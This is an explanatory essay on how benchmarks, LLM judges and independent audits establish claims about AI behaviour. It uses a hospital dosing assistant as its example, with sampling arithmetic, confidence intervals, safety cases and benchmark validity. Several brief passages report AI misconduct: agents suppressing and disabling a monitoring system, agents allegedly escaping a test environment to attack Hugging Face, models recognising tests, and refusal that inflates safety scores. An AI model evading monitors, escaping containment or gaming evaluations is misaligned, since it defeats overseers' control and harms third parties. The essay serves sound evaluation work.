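# What benchmarks, LLM judges and independent human audits can each establish about AI behaviour

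## Three ways of checking an AI system's behaviour

Companies sell AI systems that answer medical questions, screen job applicants and write software. Most recent ones use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types. To establish how such a system behaves, people have to run it and examine its output, or study records of someone else's runs, because reading the code is not enough. An evaluation is any activity that measures or describes how an AI system behaves. The company that builds the system (the developer) usually carries out the first evaluations, and hospitals, insurers and regulators then have to decide how far to rely on them.

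Suppose a developer offers a hospital an AI assistant that answers patients' questions, and claims that fewer than 1% of the assistant's conversations about medicines contain unsafe dosing advice. The hospital's purchasing manager receives three documents. The first gives the scores of the assistant and its competitors on a public set of medical questions. The second is a page of sample conversations that another language model has marked safe or unsafe. The third is an audit firm's report, signed by a partner, which concludes that the claim holds. The manager has to work out what she can conclude from each document.

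### A test, a way of grading and an accountable process

The score comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that people use to compare many systems. She can conclude from it that the assistant got a certain share of those tasks right when run with a particular harness. The harness is the software, tools, prompts and limits under which a system runs on a test. Changing it can change the score even when the model stays the same.

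Whether a model's exam scores are evidence of how well it gives dosing advice depends on construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people say it measures. An exam question describes the patient in full and has one right answer. A patient who asks whether she can take another tablet probably hasn't mentioned her weight or her other medicines. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR for its September 2026 article *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make sure results are informative outside the test's settings. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how it behaves. The article quotes Dan Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in conditions where the models believe nobody is watching. Even so, Conrad Stosz, who chairs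 an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

The conversations were marked by an LLM judge, a language model that grades an AI system's outputs against instructions or a rubric. A rubric is the written criteria by which a person or a model grades an output, and here it would have to define unsafe dosing advice. From the page, the manager can conclude only that one particular model, applying one particular rubric, passed most of these conversations. Before she can infer anything about patients, she needs to know who picked the conversations, as well as the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge flags, and if it is low, a dangerous assistant looks safe. Specificity is the share of truly acceptable outputs that the judge passes, and if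 it is low, a safe assistant looks dangerous.

The signed report is the product of an audit, which is a systematic examination of claims, systems and records against stated criteria. An audit ends in a conclusion for which a named party is responsible. The partner's signature is a sign-off, a formal statement that the claim holds, on which others may rely. Assurance is the degree of confidence in the claim that the audit gives an outsider. The signature alone does not show whether that assurance is high or low.

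A benchmark is a test, an LLM judge is a way of grading outputs, and an audit is a process that may use both, with somebody accountable for the result. Test designers often build an LLM judge into a benchmark as its scoring rule, because free-text answers rarely match an answer key word for word. If the audit firm based its conclusion on the developer's benchmark results and the same judge's grades, the manager's three documents contain only one body of evidence, and any kind of error that the judge regularly misses affects all of it. The section to read first in the signed report is the auditors' list of what they did themselves.

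### What people mean by "audit"

A document's title doesn't reliably show what kind of check it describes, because people in the field use the terms loosely. Miranda Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, found that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" interchangeably. Even "red-teaming", which is adversarial testing where people try to provoke a system into bad outputs, has more than one meaning. A developer who reports red-teaming an assistant may mean an open-ended search for unforeseen harms, which calls for a varied group of testers with few restrictions, or an attack on one known safeguard, which calls for a few specialists and a strict protocol.

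The term "audit" is also ambiguous. Some people who call for audits want companies to show that they follow a defined set of requirements, while others want measurements that a court or regulator could later use against a company. IPIE's *Global Approaches to Auditing Artificial Intelligence* attributes the fragmentation of AI auditing to this diversity of actors, approaches and purposes. In the voluntary safety pledges that President Trump and the heads of six AI companies presented in September 2026, the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", without distinguishing between the two.

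The cleanest set of definitions comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from several dozen researchers at evaluation organisations, universities and policy institutes. For them:

- evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them;
- verification is the activity of confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true;
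- an audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards.

They use "assessment" to mean evaluation, verification or both. In the hospital's case, measuring how often the assistant gives unsafe dosing advice is evaluation, and checking whether the claim of "fewer than 1%" is true is verification. The same test runs could serve for both, but verification checks a statement that may turn out false, so somebody has to decide on the exact statement beforehand.

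Brundage and colleagues' general definition of an audit requires a "qualified party" but doesn't specify whether that party must be external, so it could include companies' internal audit departments. For the most capable systems, they advocate a narrower kind, the frontier AI audit, which a third party must carry out with deep and secure access to non-public information. They wrote that this did not yet exist as of December 2025, though they counted one review among its first examples, at the lowest of their four assurance levels. In that review, the nonprofit METR assessed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

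### Human and independent

These definitions also do not require a person to read the assistant's outputs. Buyers who ask for "an independent human audit" are asking for two separate things, human review and independence, and a check can have either without the other. Human review means that people, whoever employs them, read and grade outputs or transcripts. Independence means that the developer does not influence the checker's scope, evidence, pay or publication.

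| | People grade the outputs | Software or a language model grades the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer runs the check** | The developer's own pharmacists read a sample of conversations | The developer runs automated tests before each update |
| **An outside body runs the check** | An audit firm draws its own sample and has its own clinicians read it | A university laboratory questions the assistant and grades the replies with an LLM judge |

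The two properties protect against different faults. Having a pharmacist read the conversations may make each grade more accurate, since she can notice that a dose is wrong for a child. But even an excellent reader doesn't control which conversations she is given or what the company does with her findings. Bogen notes that organisations free to design their own tests may choose the methods most likely to make them look good and play down bad results. Bogen also cites research in which companies often failed to act on what their internal evaluations found.

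The university laboratory has the opposite problem. It has no stake in the result and can publish what it likes, but its independence does not make its judge more accurate. If the judge cannot recognise an unsafe dose, the laboratory will, in good faith, report a low rate of unsafe advice.

Independent evaluators also tend to have less access. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company's statements may draw on inside knowledge, but its conflict of interest makes them less credible. Outsiders may be more credible but often lack the access they need to assess risk. That access includes enough time with the model. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release but got four. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more.

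One response is embedded assessment, in which an outside team works on the developer's premises with access to non-public systems and records. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. The evaluators are to have access like that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products. Whether the assessment still counts as independent depends on the terms of the arrangement, which the word "embedded" does not specify.

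### Scope and independence

Bogen proposes sorting the whole field by two dimensions instead of arguing about names. One dimension is the scope of the inquiry, which has four levels, from broad to narrow. An exploratory check of the hospital's assistant would let doctors, patients and carers talk to it freely and report anything that troubled them. In a structured check, they would work through a list of possible harms, such as wrong doses, privacy leaks and missed emergencies. A focused check would study dosing alone by several methods, including tracking what patients do after reading the advice. A specific check would test whether the share of unsafe conversations is below 1%.

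The other dimension is independence. It is low when a company checks itself. It is moderate when the checker is a "reasonably disinterested" party, often an outside firm under contract and sometimes an internal audit team. It is high when the checkers are people such as journalists and academics, who may have no relationship with the company and whose inquiry it cannot limit. These grades match the usual labels of first, second and third party only roughly, because independence depends on who decides which systems are examined, which questions the checkers may ask and what they may publish. Government involvement does not guarantee a high grade. Bogen rated the US AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as moderate because the parties had not disclosed the terms.

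The scheme helps to compare very different checks. In a May talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) compared New York City's audits of automated hiring tools with companies' in-house red-teaming before a release. The city's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to compute an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one demographic group divided by the highest rate for any group. This audit is narrow and fairly independent. It produces figures that people can compare across companies, but it is a poor way to discover a form of discrimination that nobody thought to measure. In-house red-teaming is broad but not independent. It can find unexpected problems while there is still time to fix them, but outsiders have little reason to trust the company's account of the results.

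Under this scheme, all three documents in the purchasing manager's file are narrow. They cover questions that someone chose in advance, about exam answers or dosing. As far as she can tell, nobody looked for harms outside those questions.

Bogen's scheme also has a gap, because neither of its two dimensions records who or what did the grading. The developer's pharmacists and its LLM judge therefore occupy the same position in the scheme when they are given the same question about the same conversations. Bogen also deliberately leaves out when a check takes place and whether it examines a model, a whole system or an organisation's procedures.

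### Producing facts and weighing them

Buck, who works at Redwood Research, divided third-party work differently in 2026 notes on the forum LessWrong. Some outside assessors generate facts by running a test and reporting what happened. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute do this when they measure dangerous capabilities, as do security testers when they try to break into a company's network. Others analyse evidence, which mostly comes from the developer, and work out what it supports. METR's review of the Anthropic sabotage report is an example, as are public scorecards such as the AI Safety Index.

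Evidence analysis requires no new tests, and sometimes no permission. In November 2026, two researchers argued on the Redwood Research blog that Google DeepMind's safety reports for its Gemini 4 models do not show that the risk of losing control of the models is low. They were disputing whether the company's conclusion follows from what it published.

Buck thinks that the two jobs need very different skills, that it is not obvious any one organisation should do both, and that it is odd how often writers treat them as one. He cites *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example. His complaint is partly fair, because the paper distinguishes evaluation from verification instead, and an auditor can verify a claim either by running a fresh test or by reading the developer's logs. But his reasons come from assessments of catastrophic risk, where getting from any single test result to the final judgement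 takes several inferences. The dosing claim takes only one. An auditor who only weighs evidence might notice that the developer's sample left out night-time conversations, and would then want to draw a better sample and have people read it. Giving that task to a separate organisation would have little benefit.

His notes also contain a question that the manager can ask about any signed report: does its conclusion rely on facts that the report leaves out? Buck calls this evidence-laundering, though he means no insult and will probably look for another term. An auditor launders evidence by writing that the rate of unsafe conversations looks acceptable on the basis of confidential records, but not by printing the number found, even though readers must trust that count. There can be good reasons for laundering, since a developer may open its records only if they stay private. In his classification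 of existing projects and proposals, assessors who only analyse evidence withhold the company's secrets or nothing, while those who withhold their own material are all running tests. Presumably much of that material is test questions, which lose their value once developers can train on them.

When a company withholds evidence, an assessor can make a best guess, which rewards companies for hiding bad results, or assume the worst, which makes the rating hard to take at face value. The scorecard project AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind found the scorecard less credible as a result. If the hospital's developer had refused to hand over its night-time logs, the audit firm would have faced the same choice, and the manager would need to know which option it took.

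## Stating the claim before choosing the check

The developer's claim about unsafe dosing advice, "fewer than 1%", doesn't define "unsafe", so two honest auditors could read the same conversations and disagree about whether it holds. One might count a reply as unsafe only when it gives a wrong dose, while the other also counts a reply that gives the adult dose without asking whether the patient is a child. The developer and the auditor have to agree on such points before the test, so that the developer can't choose a definition afterwards to suit the result.

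### Making the claim specific enough to fail

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "The assistant is safe" specifies neither the object nor the property. The developer's wording is better but still leaves much unspecified.

The claim doesn't specify which assistant it covers. The product consists of a language model, the developer's standing instructions, settings such as the temperature (which controls how much replies vary from run to run) and perhaps a drug database. Changing any of these could change the dosing advice, so *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to report the version and settings they tested. If the developer rents the model from another company, that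 company may update it without notice, as Lee and colleagues warn. Outsiders also can't confirm that the system they use is the one evaluators tested, as Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers now commonly give each component a hash, a short code that is computed from the component's file and changes if anyone alters the file.

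It also matters whether the claim counts replies or conversations. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The rates also differ. If 0.2% of replies are unsafe and a conversation has ten replies, about 2% of conversations contain an unsafe reply, assuming the errors occur independently. The developer could therefore report the 0.2% truthfully and still break its promise.

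The choice of denominator can also make the developer's results look better. "Conversations about medicines" might include every patient who asked when the pharmacy opens. If only one conversation in ten involves a dose, an overall rate of 0.5% could mean a rate of 5% in the conversations that do. The manager can accept the overall rate, but she should also ask for the rate in conversations about doses.

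With these gaps filled, the claim might read:

> Fewer than 1% of conversations in which a patient or carer asked this version of the assistant about a medicine contained unsafe dosing advice. This covers all such conversations between two stated dates, under the settings then in live use. Advice is unsafe if following it would take the patient outside the dose limits in the hospital's drug reference, or if those limits depend on age, weight or another medicine and the assistant did not ask.

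This claim is worth checking because an auditor could find it false. But it is about the past, and the manager wants to rely on it for next year's patients. To do that, she needs a reason to think that next year's patients and assistant will resemble those in the records.

### Four kinds of claim

Developers make other claims about their products, and a method that suits one kind may be useless for another.

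| Kind of claim | What the developer might claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on defined tasks | The assistant answers 90% of a published set of dosing questions correctly | Scores from a documented run on those questions |
| Rarity of a bad behaviour in use | Fewer than 1% of conversations about medicines contain unsafe dosing advice | A random sample of real conversations, and graders whose error rates the auditor knows |
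| Existence and working of a safeguard | A filter stops any reply that recommends more than the maximum dose | Inspection of the live system, deliberate attempts to get bad replies past the filter, and records of what it stopped |
| Adherence to the developer's own policy | A pharmacist approves every update before release | Dated approvals, release records and interviews with staff |

A clean set of conversations is weak evidence for the safeguard, because the model may not have produced an excessive dose that month for the filter to stop. To test the filter, the auditor has to feed it bad replies and check that nobody can turn it off. OpenAI monitored the AI agents it ran internally, but it reported in October 2026 that agents were able to suppress the monitoring system's alerts and disable it, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After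 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors OpenAI has since brought in, will receive access to models and records of flagged behaviour and interventions. It will use these to judge whether the safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

Testing an assistant's outputs cannot settle whether its developer followed its own policy. Suppose the policy requires a pharmacist to approve each update. A developer that skipped this step could, by luck, release an assistant that gives exactly the same answers as one whose updates were approved, so even faultless answers would not show that the review took place. A terrible answer would not show that it was skipped, either, since pharmacists make mistakes.

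The same holds even for a policy about outputs. Suppose the developer promises never to release a version that gives unsafe advice in more than 1% of the developer's own tests. If an auditor later measures 2%, she has found a problem with the assistant, but the developer may have tested it properly before release and measured 0.5%. She needs the test records from before the release to tell whether the developer kept its promise.

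Large AI companies publish much longer policies, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), which explains how its safety and security practices align with new laws in California and the EU. Brundage and colleagues think isolated tests of models and systems are not enough, on their own, to check every claim a company makes about safety and security. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such sessions under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified.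 The state has yet to prove its allegations. To do so, it will need evidence of what OpenAI's staff saw and did, which questioning the models will do little to provide.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

The dosing claim is about how rare unsafe advice is, so a sample can test it. But if an auditor reads 1,000 conversations and finds no unsafe advice, that doesn't by itself show that the rate is zero, or close enough to zero.

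Surgeons used to reason this way about new operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. They applied a rule that the statistician Hanley set out in 1983: if none of *n* patients suffers the event, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/*n*. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

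The rule takes only a few lines to derive. If the true rate of unsafe conversations is *p*, the chance that a single conversation is acceptable is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent conversations all are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the smaller this chance. The upper bound is the rate at which it falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. The approximation is good even for small samples. At *n* = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

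With no failures in 1,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 3,000 unsafe conversations in a million. An assistant that failed this often would still produce a clean sample about one time in twenty, so the auditor can't confidently rule that rate out. She hasn't shown that the assistant actually fails that often.

About 300 conversations, none of them unsafe, are enough to put the upper bound on the unsafe rate at 1% with 95% confidence. If one conversation is unsafe, the auditor needs about 475, and if three are, about 775. She should fix the sample size in advance, because adding conversations until the bound drops below 1% gives the developer several chances to pass. Five unsafe conversations in 1,000 is an observed rate of only 0.5%, but the upper bound is slightly above 1%, so the sample fails to establish the developer's claim at 95% confidence.

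A low failure rate is harder to establish for small groups of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule applies to subgroups such as age bands. If only 60 of the 1,000 conversations concern children, a perfect record among them is still consistent with a failure rate of 5%.

Checking a claim that an error is extremely rare takes a very large sample. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (a hallucination is something the model made up). To support that figure, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. They would first need a definition of "severe", and Pieces had developed the metrics itself. The Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation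 had found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate". Legal Newsline reported that Pieces disputed the Attorney General's account. The company paid nothing under the settlement but accepted obligations that included disclosing its products' accuracy truthfully, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024).

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a deliberately cautious figure such as this bound can backfire when people use it in later decisions. Suppose the hospital's telephone nurses give unsafe dosing advice in 0.1% of calls, a rate known from years of records. A manager who treated the assistant's upper bound of 0.3% as its actual rate would reject it as three times worse, although it might be better. Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the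 sample with what people already knew. That is probably the better basis for choosing between the nurses and the assistant. For an audit, the bound has the practical advantage that the developer and the auditor needn't first agree on how good the assistant was likely to be.

### What the rule assumes

The 3/*n* rule works only if the conversations are independent random draws from real use. If the developer leaves out night-time conversations, the bound applies only to daytime patients. If it writes the questions itself, the bound applies only to questions like those. A thousand rewordings of one question about paracetamol count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials, because an assistant that gets one right will probably get most of them right. Enlarging the sample doesn't fix these problems, and a biased sample of 100,000 gives a very tight bound on the wrong quantity.

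The system must also stay the same, both while the auditor samples and for as long as anyone relies on the result. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For the assistant, one condition would be that the developer has not replaced the model.

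The rule also assumes that the assistant behaves in the test as it does with patients. This assumption fails if the model detects the test and responds more carefully. Sampling from conversations that patients have already had largely avoids this problem.

Finally, "no failures" means that none occurred, but the auditor knows only that nobody found one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If the auditor's graders catch only half of the unsafe conversations, a clean sample of 1,000 puts the upper bound on the rate of unsafe conversations at 0.6%, double the usual bound.

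### Laying out the argument

Each of these assumptions needs evidence of its own, and a safety case is a way to keep track of it. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, the writer breaks the main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and states the argument that connects them. A case for the dosing claim would need at least these parts:

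- **The sample represents all the conversations in the period.** The evidence is the complete log and the auditor's own random selection from it.
- **The assistant did not change during the period.** The evidence is the developer's release records, or hashes if it keeps them.
- **The graders recognise unsafe advice.** The evidence is their performance on conversations whose correct grade the auditor already knows.
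- **The count is low enough.** The evidence is the number of unsafe conversations and the upper bound that follows from it.

The argument is that if all four statements are true, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. If the developer can't produce the complete log, anyone reading the case can see which statement is unsupported, and that reading more conversations won't support it. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for leaving out this step. The template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

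Engineers have long worried that safety cases turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues cite a related complaint from the AI researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They object that AI developers tend to build the case around the moment of release and argue that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers test for bird strikes, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, rather than because it passed its tests.

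This criticism matters little for the rewritten dosing claim, because a good sample can show what happened between two dates however the developer built the assistant. It matters much more if the manager wants to know that the rate will stay below 1% after the next update. The case then also needs to cover how the developer checks each update before patients use it, and the evidence for that is in the developer's records.

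## Running a benchmark and reading its score

A developer that won't hand over its complete log of conversations may offer a benchmark score instead. Suppose its benchmark consists of 1,000 prompts about medicines, worded much as patients would word them, because medical exam questions would be weak evidence about dosing advice. Six of the assistant's 1,000 answers contain unsafe dosing advice, a rate of 0.6%. The developer promised less than 1%, so the score looks like a pass.

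### From the items to the score

The work starts with the benchmark's items, which are its individual questions or tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice*, its official guidance of July 2026, asks evaluators to define what they want to measure, say what they are leaving out and, where possible, read the items themselves. For the dosing benchmark, someone has to decide how many prompts concern children, how many mention a second medicine and how many leave out the patient's weight.

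Benchmark makers could avoid most of this problem by drawing items at random from questions that patients have really asked, but few do anything similar. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their items, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. One of their examples is a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Prompts written by a pharmacist could have a similar flaw, since a pharmacist tends to mention the patient's age and the strength of the tablets, which patients may leave out.

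Next, the evaluator fixes the harness. For the assistant, this means specifying the version and settings that the claim covers, and the company whose servers run the model, because providers sometimes run the same model in ways that change what it can do. The evaluator may adjust these settings during early runs, but not on the items that will produce the reported score. The Network considers tuning on those items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. Its rule of thumb is to keep a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final run.

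Those percentages would suit the dosing benchmark badly because they would leave only 200 to 300 prompts for the final run. By the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect result on 300 prompts would only just bring the upper bound down to 1%. The developer would do better to tune on a separate set of prompts and save all 1,000 for the final run.

A run on a few items catches bugs before the full run, and complete logs let other people check the result. Scoring is simple when an item has one right answer, and 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared at least some answers with an answer key. But a person or an LLM judge has to grade dosing advice, and the grader's mistakes become part of the score.

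The evaluator also has to decide how to combine several attempts at the same item. Capability evaluators often report Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. That suits a programmer, who can test each attempt and keep one that works, but a patient gets one answer and usually can't check it. A comparable safety figure would be the share of prompts that produce an unsafe answer at least once in ten attempts. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 10% of the time, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, while ten runs will catch it at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

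### How far chance could move the score

Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would probably not have produced exactly six unsafe answers. A confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with the result, given this kind of luck. If the true rate is *p*, the standard error of a rate measured on *n* prompts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The interval therefore contains every *p* for which

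|0.006 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1000)

This gives a range of about 0.3% to 1.3%, called the Wilson interval. At the upper end, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 0.7, the distance from 0.6% to 1.3%. A cruder formula, which calculates the standard error from the observed 0.6%, gives 0.1% to 1.1%, but it works badly for rare events. For example, after a run with no failures, it gives an interval of zero width.

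The score does not establish the claim, because the interval extends past 1%. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% would give six or fewer unsafe answers in about one run out of eight. The one-sided bound used earlier for samples of conversations is about 1.2% here, which is also above 1%. If the developer had measured the same 0.6% on about 2,400 prompts, the upper end of the interval would have fallen to 1%.

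Running the old prompts again is cheaper than writing new ones, but it answers a different question. The US standards agency NIST explained the difference in February 2026 in NIST's *New Report*, which summarises its statistical guide for evaluators. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar items. Suppose there are *n* items and the evaluator runs each one *k* times. Let *B* be the variance between items and *W* the average variance between runs of the same item. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the score has a variance of

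(*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*

Extra runs shrink only the *W* term, so the uncertainty from the choice of items remains. If the score is used only to estimate accuracy on the benchmark's own items, those items are fixed and the variance is just *W*/(*kn*). A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the benchmark's own items but not for the wider population of items.

Confusing repeated runs with new prompts could make the developer's claim look proven. Suppose the developer runs its 1,000 prompts five times and the same six fail every time, giving 30 unsafe answers out of 5,000. If it treats these as answers to 5,000 separate prompts, the interval narrows to about 0.4% to 0.9%. But the extra runs add no information about how the assistant would handle a new prompt, so the right interval is still 0.3% to 1.3%.

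Repeated runs also show whether a system fails consistently. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes running 14 models as agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), with five runs per task. The same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. Two agents with equal accuracy may therefore fail in different ways, one on the same few tasks each time and the other unpredictably. In the dosing example, failures on the same six prompts in every run would be easier for the developer to fix than failures on six different prompts each time. Unpredictable failures would also mean that a prompt the model handles correctly today may fail tomorrow.

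### What a one-off evaluation adds

Outside evaluators sometimes test a single system shortly before its release instead of relying on a fixed public benchmark. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, did this with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In practice runs, the institutes' staff noticed that an early version of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so they changed the prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors and ran the tests again. With a fixed harness, some of those formatting problems would probably have looked like a lack of skill. The UK institute had developed 32 of its 47 cybersecurity challenges privately, and US government security experts read transcripts of the US institute's runs.

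This attention made the scores harder to compare. o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%) at least once in ten attempts, while the best of the older models solved 14 (35%). The institutes' formula gives a standard error of about eight percentage points for o1's score. Their error bars showed one standard error on each side, which corresponds to about 68% confidence rather than 95%, and did not include how much the results might change with a different agent design. The institutes warned that their agent software might suit some models better than others.

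The institutes called their results "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time" and said nobody should take them as an indication that o1 was safe or fit for release. They had access for a limited period, and the version they tested did not have all its final safeguards. They wrote that a longer evaluation with more resources could have reached clearer conclusions.

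Official advice has since become more detailed. In January 2026, NIST published draft practices for benchmark evaluations. The Network's July guidance builds on them and says evaluators should run several trials per item, report uncertainty, keep full logs, check for leaked test items and look for cheating. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that the institutes had already agreed on some of the principles, and that other people should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation and reproduce its results.

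This guidance is mostly about capabilities, which leaves a gap for the hospital. It excludes the interpretation of results and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, as the dosing benchmark does. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that evaluators also disagree about how to test whole systems rather than models, although the Singapore institute has since written about it. A draft that NIST released in August may be more useful to a buyer. It gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

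### Whether the test measures what its name promises

The interval accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not for the possibility that the benchmark measures the wrong thing, which many benchmark makers do little to rule out. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its subject, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies released without peer review.

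One way to check a benchmark is to see whether other tests of the same property rank models in the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that were usable. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed with one another, but those in different categories agreed about as well as those in the same category. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly. Some pairs of bias tests, and some pairs of tests of refusal (declining harmful requests), had correlations that were close to zero or negative.

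One item in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore raise its model's BBQ score by improving the model's reading comprehension.

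The scoring method also matters. Desai and colleagues could better predict how similar two benchmarks' rankings were from whether both used an LLM judge than from whether both were meant to measure the same concept. They don't regard weak agreement as proof of bad construction, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't correlate. That is fair, but a buyer given one number labelled "safety" still doesn't know which part of safety it measures.

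In their results, models that scored well on refusing harmful requests also tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model turns down harmless ones. This matters to the hospital because an assistant that told every patient to ask a pharmacist would give no unsafe dosing advice and get a perfect score. The manager should therefore ask how many of the 994 acceptable answers actually answered the question.

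### Broken items and leaked answers

Even when a benchmark tests the right subject, its answer key may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Experts had screened the tasks in 2024, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would have failed.

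About 16% of the benchmark's tasks (82) are flawed. A model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could mean better programming or more knowledge of the test.

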